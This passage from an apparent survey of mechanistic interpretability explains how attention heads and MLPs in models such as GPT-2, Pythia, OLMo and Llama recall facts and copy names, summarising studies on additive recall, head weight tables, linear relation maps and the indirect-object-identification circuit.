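Misfires also seem to affect the model's final ranking. On the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" came first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Rome" might rank high because the model represents it much like "Italy", but similarity is a weaker explanation for why "computer science" ranked fourteenth on "Alan Turing is a professor at the university of".

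### How the sum reaches one answer

The scores in this example are invented. Each row shows what one group of components adds to three candidate words on the Colosseum prompt.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Mixed heads | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| MLPs | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Total | 6.9 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The subject heads put "Rome" slightly ahead, and the relation heads and MLPs put "Spain" slightly ahead. Only the mixed heads rank "Italy" first, by 0.2. Added together, the scores still put "Italy" 2.6 ahead of "Spain", which makes it about 13 times as likely. If the prompt were about the city, the subject heads would contribute the same scores, but the relation heads and MLPs would raise cities instead of countries, and "Rome" would rank first.

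In Pythia-2.8b, Chughtai and colleagues estimated that subject heads supply 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares leave out several components that lowered the score. They also removed each group's direct contribution to the scores, while leaving its effect on later components intact, and measured how much this raised the model's loss, which grows as the model gives the right answer less probability.

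| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

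How much each group of heads contributes varies a lot by topic. Subject heads hardly matter for sports, probably because mixed heads extract most of the information there. Relation heads hardly matter for nutrients.

These contributions add up in any transformer, because every output score is a sum. The empirical claim is that they are independent, meaning that subject heads write the same thing for any relation and relation heads write the same thing for any subject. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that combining several simple circuits may be easier for models than carrying out one longer chain of steps. Small contributions to wrong answers also do little harm, since the softmax turns a moderate lead into a large difference in probability.

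Independence held less well in the larger Pythia-6.9b. There the relation head L26H6 favored "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, even though it attended only to the relation. When Chughtai and colleagues blocked attention from the relation's tokens to the subject, the head promoted the same sports for everyone, because it had relied on subject information that earlier heads moved to the relation. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

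### Copying the subject and converting it

Lv and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-2 small and 225 prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", made from 15 countries and 15 wordings. They applied the logit lens to the final token after each layer, counting layers from 0. The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. An additive account doesn't obviously explain why "France" appears first, since France isn't a capital.

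Path patching identified L9H8 and L10H0 as the heads that helped the right answer most. Both attended mainly to the country. The more they attended to it, the more they promoted the country's own name, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.90. L9H8 did more than copy the name. When Lv and colleagues passed the country's vector through the head's OV matrix, the right capital appeared among the top five words, and some capitals appeared even when they used the raw word vector. Ferrando and colleagues also note this double role in their survey. On prompts about which company developed a product, L9H8 was inactive, while L10H0 still helped.

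The switch from country to capital happened in the MLP of layer 10. The country still led after that layer's attention heads, and the capital led after its MLP. To find out what the MLP contributed, Lv and colleagues approximated its output as a weighted sum of the head outputs in the same layer and the incoming residual stream, plus a fixed vector $b$:

$$m^{\ell} \approx b^{\ell} + \sum_h w_h^{\ell}\, a_h^{\ell} + w_r^{\ell}\, x^{\ell-1}$$

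In layer 9, L9H8 had the largest weight, 0.08, and all but two of the others were negative. Lv and colleagues conclude that the MLP makes this head's output stand out. A boost of 8% is small, so most of the effect would have to come from weakening other heads, one of which had a weight of −0.64. In layer 10, the researchers projected $b$ onto the plane containing the unembedding vectors of the country and the capital. The projection pointed almost exactly from the country toward the capital, with a cosine similarity of 0.946.

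Chance could explain that figure, since a plane has only two dimensions and a random vector would line up at least this well about one time in ten. Lv and colleagues found the same tendency in GPT-2 medium (0.661), GPT-2 large (0.821) and the product prompts (0.635), which makes chance less likely. But in GPT-2 large, the capital first edged ahead at layer 22, five layers before the layer where the alignment was strongest and where they placed the conversion (layer 27).

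Because $b$ is one vector for the whole set of prompts, it can only push from country names toward capital names in general, not toward Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. This is similar to how the MLPs in Pythia raise the logits of all words of the right kind. The particular capital has to come from somewhere else, possibly from the capitals that L9H8 writes. The approximation isn't exact, so the MLP may also do some country-specific conversion that $b$ leaves out.

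Whether the country's name appears early depends on the wording. With prompts like "France's capital is", the country's probability at layer 9 fell from about 50% to 5%, and "located" became the most common top prediction. The same two heads still mattered, and the capital still overtook the country at layer 10. GPT-2 small also performs this task poorly. Without examples in the prompt, it gave the capital an average probability of 5.5% and tended to predict safe continuations such as "not". Lv and colleagues attribute part of this poor performance to the last layer, where many heads attend to the first token and write common words, and the MLP pushes toward an average word. Counteracting both effects raised the capital's probability to 25.9%.

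### What 25 upper heads carry

Direct attribution shows which words a head promotes, but later layers may use information that doesn't correspond to any word. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) recover more of this information by finding different prompts that give a head nearly the same output. Later layers receive almost the same signal from the head for all of these prompts, so what the prompts have in common is the information the output carries. To find them, they trained a second language model to generate prompts from a head's output, then ran those prompts through the original model and kept the ones that produced a close enough output.

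They applied this to 25 heads in the upper half of GPT-2 XL, chosen because they contribute most often at the final token of factual prompts. Six heads almost always carried only the relation. For one of them, the generated prompts had different subjects but all contained "developed by". Five others almost always carried only information about the subject. The method doesn't rely on the unembedding, and its results support the division into subject and relation heads.

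The content of the subject heads fits more than one account. For one input, the prompts generated from L29H9 all related to the Czech Republic, so the head carried an attribute of the subject. For another, they all named Nokia, so it carried something close to the subject itself, as in a conversion. Most of these heads also showed no clear preference for one kind of attribute. The same head could carry a person's sport on one prompt and the fact that the subject is an electronic product on another, whereas L22H17 in Pythia is narrowly specialized.

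Some heads had no fixed role. L35H19 carried the information that the subject was related to the Philippines for one prompt and the relation "performs on" for another. Assigning each head one label or averaging over many prompts can hide this switching.

The readings are fairly coarse. On average, only 36% of the generated prompts were close enough to count, and Huang and colleagues used a looser threshold than for simpler tasks because the decoder produced too few close matches. They also trained the decoder only on cases where a head put less than 60% of its attention on the first token, since heads often attend there when they are inactive. The results therefore describe what a head carries when it is active, but they don't rule out that the relation helps determine whether it becomes active, which is how selection would have to work.

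### Head roles during training

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) studied how specialized heads develop, using 40 training snapshots of OLMo-7B, an open model with 1,024 attention heads, and 160 facts from ten relations. They traced each predicted token to the heads and MLPs that contributed to it. They grouped the heads by which tokens the heads helped predict: tokens throughout the sentence (general), the subject and answer (entity), the answers for one relation, or the answer for one fact.

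The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423. General heads increased from 94 to 233, heads for one relation's answers from 8 to 78, and heads for a single fact's answer from 11 to 99. General heads had a 95% chance of keeping their role from one snapshot to the next, while heads for a single fact had a 48% chance of keeping theirs and a 29% chance of becoming inactive.

The overlap between the single-fact heads in the finished model and those in the previous snapshot was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. However, the previous snapshot was taken 838 billion tokens into a run of about 2.7 trillion, so the comparison covers a long stretch of training. MLPs changed roles less often, and most stayed general. Hakimi and colleagues caution that they used a stricter threshold for MLPs, and that treating a whole MLP as one unit makes it look more general than its individual neurons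 may be.

These roles are defined by when a head contributes, not by what it writes, so a head specific to one relation's answers could be a subject, relation or mixed head in Chughtai and colleagues' terms. The study's results don't support any one of the three accounts over the others, but they suggest that a map of which heads handle a particular fact may be out of date after a few thousand more training steps.

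### When the answer depends on the request

If the model copies the subject and converts it later, the answer should depend on the subject's identity at the final token before the conversion and on the retrieved attribute after it. Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, measured both kinds of dependence with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" They estimated a content component, which distinguishes Africa, Asia and Europe, from the vectors at the end of the question. They also estimated a request direction, which is the difference between the vectors for a question about Kenya and one about China after removing the content component. The relation is the same in every question, so "request" here means which country the question is about.

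In Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, which has 36 layers, the request direction distinguished the two countries at every layer. Layers 28 to 36 were the only ones where deleting it reduced the right answer's lead more than random changes of the same size did. Deleting the content component had this effect from layer 27 onward. These ranges overlap almost completely, which doesn't fit a clean sequence of copying followed by conversion.

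Wei and colleagues also reversed the request direction at layer 32, moving a question about Kenya toward one about China. This shifted the content at layer 36 toward the wrong continent and changed the preferred answer in 15 of 96 questions. Replacing the whole vector changed all 96. Information about the country at the final token can therefore influence which continent later layers produce, as a conversion would require. However, the content component has only two dimensions, so it may have missed some continent information that the request direction contains. Deleting the request direction left every answer correct, and the effect of deleting it on later content was inconclusive.

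In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues named two countries and asked for the continent of the first or the second. For all pairs, they used one request direction that captures whether the question asks about the first or second country. They tested it on 24 new pairs in three instruction-tuned models. In all three, deleting this direction did less damage in the later layers they had chosen than in the earlier ones, while deleting content remained damaging.

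| | Qwen-2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 36 | 28 | 34 |
| Layers where deleting content does damage | 27–36 | 14–28 | 18–34 |
| Layers compared for the request (earlier; later) | 29, 31; 32, 34 | 15, 24; 28 | 24; 25, 30 |
| Pattern across layers | request signal grows before lasting dependence on content | no sustained range where the request matters | request and content partly overlap in the middle layers |

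The evidence for the decline was weakest in Llama, where the earlier effect of the request did not reliably hold up when Wei and colleagues refitted the direction on fewer examples. In Qwen, the result depended on how they defined the request. In layers 32 to 36, deleting the shared direction did less harm than the most damaging random change, but a direction built separately for each pair of countries still mattered. The pair-specific deletions were about five times as large, so the experiment can't separate the effect of direction from that of size. One possible reading is that late layers no longer need information about which position the question asked about but still use the identity of the country.

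### Where the accounts fit and where they conflict

Much of the evidence for selection also fits addition. Extraction rates fall when the final token can't attend to the relation, but they would also fall in an additive model, because the relation heads would lose their input and the model would have no basis for choosing between "Italy" and "Rome". The two accounts differ on what individual heads do, and the whole-layer experiments couldn't isolate those heads. In Pythia-2.8b, the misfires contradict the idea that heads read only the requested attribute from the subject, although a few country heads do change their attention depending on the relation.

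Addition and conversion are similar. Because scores add up, an MLP that moves "Paris" past "France" must add more to "Paris" than to "France". An MLP that raises all capitals would do this without looking anything up, provided that the heads already favored "Paris" over other capitals. A stricter version of conversion, in which heads deliver only the country and the MLP retrieves its capital, conflicts with the Pythia results, where MLPs didn't favor the right attribute. It also fits poorly with L9H8, a head that writes capitals itself. Hochman and colleagues also argue against the idea that specific MLP layers store individual facts, because recalling a fact in their experiments required several layers to work together.

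The claim that the subject and relation contribute fully independently is harder to defend. It fails for a relation head in Pythia-6.9b, and even in Pythia-2.8b the mixed heads read information about the subject from the relation's tokens. Addition may describe the last step well but miss some of the earlier mixing of subject and relation information.

The choice of facts may also explain part of the disagreement. Lv and colleagues used countries as subjects, and because country names are common words, the logit lens easily reveals a copied subject. If a head copied "Beats Music" to the final token, the vector might not resemble any single word in the vocabulary, and direct attribution could miss the copy. The Nokia example from GPT-2 XL suggests that heads sometimes copy the subject itself in questions that aren't about capitals.

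## What the weights of attribute-extracting heads contain

A head that writes "Italy" when it attends to "Colosseum" may store the link between the two in its OV matrix, or it may only translate what earlier layers have put into the subject's vector. Geva and colleagues argued in 2023 that heads often store such links, contrary to a common belief that only MLPs do. Most later evidence favors translation, although that evidence covers some relations much better than others.

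### Reading a head's weights as a table of words

An OV matrix turns one internal vector into another, so its numbers mean little on their own. To make them readable, researchers place the matrix between the model's input and output vocabularies:

$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,U$$

$E$ has one row for each token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and $U$ has one column for each token's unembedding vector. $M$ therefore has a row for every input token and a column for every output token. Ignoring normalization, the entry $M_{s,t}$ is the amount the head would add to the score of $t$ if it attended only to a position that contained just the embedding of $s$.

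In GPT-2 XL, we compute the row for "iPod" in head 3 of layer 37 by multiplying the token's embedding, which has 1,600 numbers, by the head's OV matrix and comparing the result with the output vectors of about 50,000 tokens. The highest entries include "Macintosh", "iPod", "Mac", "Perse", "Apple" and "MacBook". "Apple" is the right answer to a question about who makes the iPod Classic, but nothing in the row marks it as the maker rather than just another related word. "Perse" has no obvious connection to the product.

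The full table has about 2.5 billion entries, but the head's value and output matrices together have only about 205,000 numbers. The entries therefore can't all vary independently, and input words with similar embeddings get similar rows.

Geva and colleagues used such tables, with the input embeddings on both sides, to look for the facts in their extraction events. They counted a match if the attribute was among the top ten entries in any subject token's row of some head's table. They found matches for 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, with the GPT-2 XL matches spread over 150 heads. If the search covered only the 25 heads of the layer where the event took place, random tables would produce a match about 0.5% of the time for each subject token, so these rates are far above chance. Random tables are easy to beat, however, because related words tend to have similar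 vectors.

Some matches don't look like stored facts about the subject.

| Head in GPT-2 XL | Subject | Token that matched | Attribute | Other words high in the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 37, head 3 | iPod Classic | iPod | Apple | Macintosh, Mac, Beck |
| layer 33, head 13 | Barry Zito | ito | pitcher | Baseball, infield, Bethesda |
| layer 44, head 16 | Philippus van Limborch | van | Amsterdam | Dutch, Holland, Vanessa |

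Based on the last row, the head would promote Amsterdam for anyone with "van" in their name. That is a reasonable guess for a Dutch theologian, but it requires no information about Limborch himself.

Seven heads each extracted the attribute for at least 10% of queries. Geva and colleagues call them "knowledge hubs" because the strongest entries in the heads' tables cover hundreds of associations. Some of these are facts, such as "Helsinki" with "Finnish" and "Blackhawks" with "Chicago". Others are again guesses from names, such as one head's links from "Sven" to "Swedish", "Norwegian" and "Danish".

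### Scoring heads for a named relation

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this reading into a general method called MAPS. Instead of looking for one fact at a time, they took a list $D_R$ of word pairs that express a relation $R$ and measured how many of them appear in a head's table:

$$\phi_R = \frac{1}{|D_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in D_R} \mathbb{1}\left[t \in \text{top-}k(M_s)\right]$$

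Here $M_s$ is the row for $s$, and $k$ is 10 for most relations, or 25 in the Llama models, whose vocabulary is larger. A head counts as implementing the relation if its score is at least 0.15. For example, the list for GPT-2 XL has 43 countries whose name and capital are each a single token. The best head scores 0.98, so the right capital is near the top of the row for all but one country in its table.

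The MAPS evaluation covers six models (GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, two sizes of Pythia and two of Llama 3.1) and 20 relations in four categories. The algorithmic category includes mapping a word to its first letter, the linguistic category includes turning adjectives into comparatives, and the translation category covers translation from English. The fourth category, knowledge, has only five relations, and heads implement them to very different degrees. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best head scores 0.49 for capitals but only 0.18 for linking products to companies.

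To check that training produced these patterns, Elhelo and Geva replaced the heads' matrices with random ones of the same mean and spread. No random matrix reached the threshold in five models. In GPT-2 XL, five random matrices did, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads. Similar embeddings alone therefore can't explain the scores.

They also compared the tables with the heads' outputs when the model runs. On prompts such as "This is a document about England", they recorded whether each head's output at the last token ranked "London" near the top. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and the score from the weights was 0.85 for capitals and 0.49 for products. For names of several tokens, the correlation was no more than 0.05 below the single-token figure in 53 of 64 combinations of model and relation.

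Finally, they removed the highest-scoring heads for a relation by setting their outputs at the final token to zero, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. The table shows accuracy before and after removal, with the result for random heads in parentheses.

| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 12B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
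| Country to capital | 0.88 → 0.00 (0.86) | 0.97 → 0.00 (0.95) | 0.89 → 0.22 (0.91) | 0.84 → 0.29 (0.85) |
| Country to language | 0.96 → 0.08 (0.94) | 1.00 → 0.08 (0.96) | 0.98 → 0.49 (0.99) | 0.96 → 0.90 (0.96) |
| Product to company | 0.40 → 0.08 (0.40) | not tested | 0.54 → 0.51 (0.56) | 0.67 → 0.64 (0.67) |

The heads that MAPS identifies are clearly necessary in the older models. In the Llama models, they are still necessary for capitals but hardly needed for products, so either MAPS misses the heads that matter for products or the model can work without the ones MAPS identifies.

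These checks show that MAPS finds heads that produce capitals, but not that the heads store them, because removing a head that only translates facts stored elsewhere would break recall just as thoroughly. To build the tables for every model except Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP before applying the head's matrix. This brings the input closer to what heads normally read, but the MLP could itself have supplied the link between France and Paris. The 70B model's tables skip this step, and its best head still scores 0.87 for capitals. But each table is a product of three matrices, so the link could lie in the embedding of "France" instead of in the head.

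### A head that reads out an athlete's sport

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) separated the lookup from the readout for one relation, the sport an athlete plays. They gave Pythia-2.8b the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, using only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Names make a good test because a single token usually doesn't determine the sport. Neither "Tim" nor "Duncan" clearly indicates basketball, so the model has to combine them before it can look up the sport.

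Attention heads in layers 0 and 1 combine the tokens of the name at its last token. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 then turn this combination into a vector from which a linear map can extract the sport. Heads from layer 16 upward attend from the final token to the name and raise the score of the correct sport.

The most important of these heads is L16H20. The Google DeepMind team multiplied the head's OV matrix by the unembedding vectors of the three sports, which gave a linear classifier that needed no training. Replacing everything the model does from layer 16 onward with this classifier lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The classifier was already right about 90% of the time when applied to the vector at the name's last token at layer 6, ten layers before the head normally reads it.

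The lookup also works without later heads or the rest of the prompt. The team fed the model only the athlete's name and replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onward with their averages. The classifier still reached 85% at layer 6, and 94% when more MLP layers were included. Removing either of the first two attention layers broke the lookup.

L16H20 also acts at the athlete's name, where it attends to its own position and writes information about the sport. The next five most important heads get much of their effect by reading this output. So one head can pass a fact to others before any of them writes it at the final token. L22H17, which wrote "basketball" for Michael Jordan in Chughtai and colleagues' experiments, mattered consistently only for basketball players and some baseball players.

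The 98% figure alone doesn't rule out that L16H20 memorized which athlete plays what, because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels for 1,500 points in the 2,560 dimensions of Pythia-2.8b's vectors. Stronger evidence against memorization comes from a separate classifier that the team trained on the name vectors. By layer 6, it had good accuracy on athletes it had not seen in training, which is possible only if players of the same sport share something in their vectors. The MLPs must have added this shared part, and L16H20 only has to connect it to the word "basketball".

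### Linear maps from subject to attribute

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether other relations allow a similar readout. They treated everything between the subject's vector $s$ at a middle layer and the model's last vector at the final token as one function, and approximated it for each relation by

$$F(s) \approx \beta W s + b$$

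$W$ is the average Jacobian over eight example subjects. A Jacobian records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. The constant $b$ is the same for every subject, and $\beta$ corrects for $W$ underestimating the size of the changes. The map is faithful for a subject if it gives the same top word as the full model.

For 48% of the 47 relations tested in GPT-J, the map was faithful for most subjects. Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backward to work out how the vector for Miles Davis would have to change for his instrument to be the guitar instead of the trumpet. For relations with faithful maps, such edits usually changed the model's answer as intended. Maps built from the subject's raw embedding instead of its middle-layer vector were much less faithful, so the readout depends on enrichment.

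The method fails badly for some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method reproduced more than 6% of those answers. The worst cases were mostly relations whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found the same spread in OLMo-3-7B, where the map was faithful for 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They then tried to predict how faithful the map would be for each relation without using the relation itself. They used the neutral prompt "{} is known for" to build a readout of what the model associates with each subject, and recorded how highly this readout ranked the model's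 answer to the actual question. Across 28 relations, this score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74. A relation seems to be linearly readable mainly when the answer is already prominent in the subject's vector. In six other models the correlation was weaker, between 0.43 and 0.69, and for fathers, mothers and chief executives the maps did even worse than the score predicted.

For 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city, they also combined the constant from the capital map with the subject's term $\beta W s$ from the largest-city map. The hybrid map gave the capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital map, while the constant alone gave none. So the subject's term was nearly interchangeable between the two relations, and the constant determined which kind of city the map produced. This fits the additive account of recall.

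Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested each relation's map on the subjects of every other relation. Many maps worked outside their own relation, some with more than 70% accuracy, because they extract broad properties. Finding the country of a capital city and finding the country of a food, for example, both involve reading "country" from the vector. A map fitted to cities that also finds the country of a food can't be relying on stored city-country pairs. Some overlaps concern spelling rather than meaning. The map for a word's first letter also does well at superlatives, probably because "bigger" and "biggest" begin with much the same letters as "big".

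### Where a transformer could store a fact

Mathematical constructions show what heads are capable of storing. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start from a matrix that adds up one term for each pair of a subject $x$ and its answer $f(x)$:

$$W = \sum_x e_x^{\top} u_{f(x)} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad e_s W = (e_s \cdot e_s)\,u_{f(s)} + \sum_{x \neq s} (e_s \cdot e_x)\, u_{f(x)}$$

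If the embeddings are random, they are nearly at right angles to each other, so the products $e_s \cdot e_x$ for different subjects are close to zero. The right answer stands out against a little noise from the other pairs. The number of pairs a head's matrix can hold grows roughly with the model's dimension times the head's internal dimension. In GPT-2 XL that product is 1,600 × 64, or about 100,000, before logarithmic factors that lower it, so a head could store hundreds of facts. This estimate assumes that every subject has a different answer. When many subjects share an answer, as athletes share a sport, the guaranteed capacity can shrink to about the model's dimension.

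Nichani and colleagues extended this to questions with a subject and a relation. They proved that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can answer all of them if the number of parameters in either its attention heads or its MLP is roughly proportional to the number of facts. The attention heads and the MLP can also store the facts jointly.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) describes a third possibility, in which the model learns its embeddings and stores the facts in them. In its construction, each subject's embedding is made up of blocks, one for each relation. A person's vector might contain a code for London, then one for physicist, then one for English. A small MLP can select the requested block, or the model can use one head per relation instead. Neither the MLP nor the heads store facts about particular people. The embedding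 dimension has to grow only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects.

| Where the facts are | What the head contributes | What grows with the number of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Head's value and output matrices | the answer itself | attention parameters |
| MLP | information about subject and relation | MLP parameters |
| Subject's vector | the block for the requested relation | the table of embeddings |

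The facts still take up space in the last arrangement, because every subject needs its own vector, but the mechanism that reads them now stays small.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see which solution they would learn. With 16 relations, models with learned embeddings memorized every fact at 128 dimensions, while models with frozen random embeddings needed 512. They then invented new facts and rewrote the subjects' embeddings to encode them, leaving the MLP unchanged. The model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts without retraining, so its MLP had learned to select facts from the embeddings rather than store them. These models spread their attention evenly over the prompt, so the experiments didn't test the version with one head per relation, which has only been proved possible.

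In models too small for the task, 78 to 84% of wrong answers were true facts about the right subject but for the wrong relation. Subject heads in Pythia make similar errors.

Real models can combine these arrangements. Names usually have several tokens, so the blocks can't all be in the embeddings, but early MLPs could look up the facts and write them into the subject's vector for upper heads to read. Rohweder and colleagues make the same point. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) shows that MLPs can store the facts while attention heads only move them. It introduces fact-adaptive accuracy, which measures whether a model recalls facts from its MLP or has memorized them in its attention weights. Small transformers scored above 99%, but only after design changes that included fixing the heads' value and output matrices so that the matrices couldn't store facts.

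### Telling storage from translation

Both accounts predict that a head writes "Apple" when it attends to the iPod Classic, but their predictions differ for new or altered vectors.

| Test | If the head stores the fact | If the head translates |
|---|---|---|
| Train a linear map on some subjects and try it on others | may fail, since the vector need only identify the subject | works |
| Remove what the subject's vector shares with others that have the same attribute | head still writes the attribute | head stops writing it |
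| Add that shared part to the vector of an unfamiliar subject | little effect | head writes the attribute |

Hernandez and colleagues derived each map from the model's own weights, so the maps' success on new subjects doesn't settle the first test. A head applies the same OV matrix to every subject, so a Jacobian measured on eight subjects would include any pairs that the head stores about others. The test requires a map derived from examples alone, as with the athletes.

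Ravfogel and colleagues ran this version on five pretrained models, using people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They trained linear maps on 80% of the subjects and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, the right answer's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1/rank) was 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films, where 1 means it always came first. On a second dataset, drawn from Wikipedia and limited to facts the models knew, the right answer came first 53 to 55% of the time, compared with 14 to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Many attributes are therefore present in the subject's vector in a common form before any upper head reads it. These results don't prove that the heads use that form, and the maps missed a large share of facts.

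Both accounts have the most trouble explaining how the model recalls chief executives. If the subject's vector contained the name in a simple form, a linear map should find it. If a head stored the name, the Jacobian should recover at least some of the company-executive pairs, since the head's OV matrix is also linear. More likely, recall here takes several steps, and MLPs or changes in attention contribute after information has left the subject's position.

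Matches in the vocabulary tables don't show which account is right, because the head's input differs from the table's. In the iPod example, the matching row belongs to "iPod", but most of the subject's information moves from its last token, "Classic". By layer 37, the vector at "Classic" is the sum of an embedding and the outputs of 36 layers. The head may respond mainly to what those layers added, in which case the row for the word "iPod" is irrelevant to the answer. A single name can also have associations unrelated to the person. When Rohweder and colleagues read out what OLMo associated with the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top result was the beginning of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its whistleblowing service.

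A missing match is equally weak evidence that a head does not store a fact. A head could store a fact about Tim Duncan under a representation that early layers build from both names, and the table's rows for "Tim" and "Duncan" would not show it. The remaining 60 to 70% of extraction events could include many such cases. To find them, researchers would have to build the rows from the vectors that heads read, then remove from each row what its subject shares with other subjects that have the same attribute.

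## Name-mover heads and the copying of words from the prompt

Copying a word from the prompt requires no stored fact, so researchers can study how upper heads move the word without explaining how the model retrieves a fact. The best-known study of this kind is Wang and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2 small.

### The task and the heads that write the name

The next word in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification. A simple way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

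Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from 15 sentence templates and 100 first names, with either name coming first. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the correct name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. The correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because the sentence can continue with other words, such as "the".

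The researchers traced the circuit backward from the output. They replaced each head's output at the final token with its output on a prompt that had three unrelated names and no repetition. They used path patching to measure only the effect that didn't pass through other heads. Replacing the output of L9H6, L9H9 or L10H0 (written as 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in the paper) caused a large drop in the logit difference. Replacing the output of L10H7 or L11H10 increased it, because these heads normally lower the correct name's score.

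The first three are the name-mover heads. On average, they gave 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. Across 500 prompts, the more a head attended to a name, the more strongly its output pointed toward that name's unembedding vector, with a correlation above 0.81. All three had copy scores above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The copy score is calculated as if the head attended fully to one name, so it shows that these heads copy names in general but not how they choose between Mary and John.

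### How earlier heads steer the name movers

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of this choice in the query, the vector at the final token, rather than in the keys, the vectors at the positions a head can attend to. They expected the vector at "Mary" to contain little information about the task because the name comes early in the sentence.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries: L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". These heads therefore steer attention away from the repeated name. Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the grammatical subject, John. The heads attend from the final token mainly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51.

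The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name or a particular position. To distinguish the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had different names, different name positions or both. The table shows the resulting logit difference, where a negative value means the model gives the repeated name the higher logit.

| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
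|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits all six values well:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the reversed one, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name. When both are reversed, the signal directs the name movers to "John", and they copy it even though it is the wrong name. The position seems to be relative, because adding words at the start of the sentence had almost no effect (3.57, compared with 3.56).

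The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" themselves, so they must get its position from two other kinds of heads, which act at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", "went", which they can find because previous-token heads have recorded at "went" that the word before it was "John". Induction heads usually help a model continue a repeated sequence, which here would mean predicting "went" after the second "John", but in this circuit their output mainly helps locate the first "John".

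Wang and colleagues checked this by patching both kinds of heads. Changing the position information had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8%. These heads therefore mostly pass on a word's position, and the word itself moves only in the last step.

| Kind of head | Number | Active at | Attends mainly to |
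|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | final token | second "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final token | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final token | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final token | varies |

The backup heads take over when the name movers are missing. The counts in the table add up to the preprint's 26 heads, which account for 1.1% of all combinations of head and token position. In the abstract of the version published in 2023, Wang and colleagues count 28 heads, also in seven classes. Later work, including the error analysis below, often uses the 26-head version.

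*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) helps explain why the work is split between heads. It describes a one-layer, one-head model trained on a simplified version of the task. The head learned to copy names but attended about equally to both, so each got a probability of about 0.5. A head in the first layer reads the word vectors before any other component has compared them, so it has no information about which name occurs twice.

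### The signals depend on the sentence

Wang and colleagues averaged over many prompts, which can hide differences between prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. For each head, they split the query and key vectors into contributions from earlier components along separate directions. They removed the most influential contributions until the head's attention to the chosen word fell below a threshold. The removed contributions form the signal that made the head attend to that word. Another language model wrote a short description of each signal, based on texts in which it was strong.

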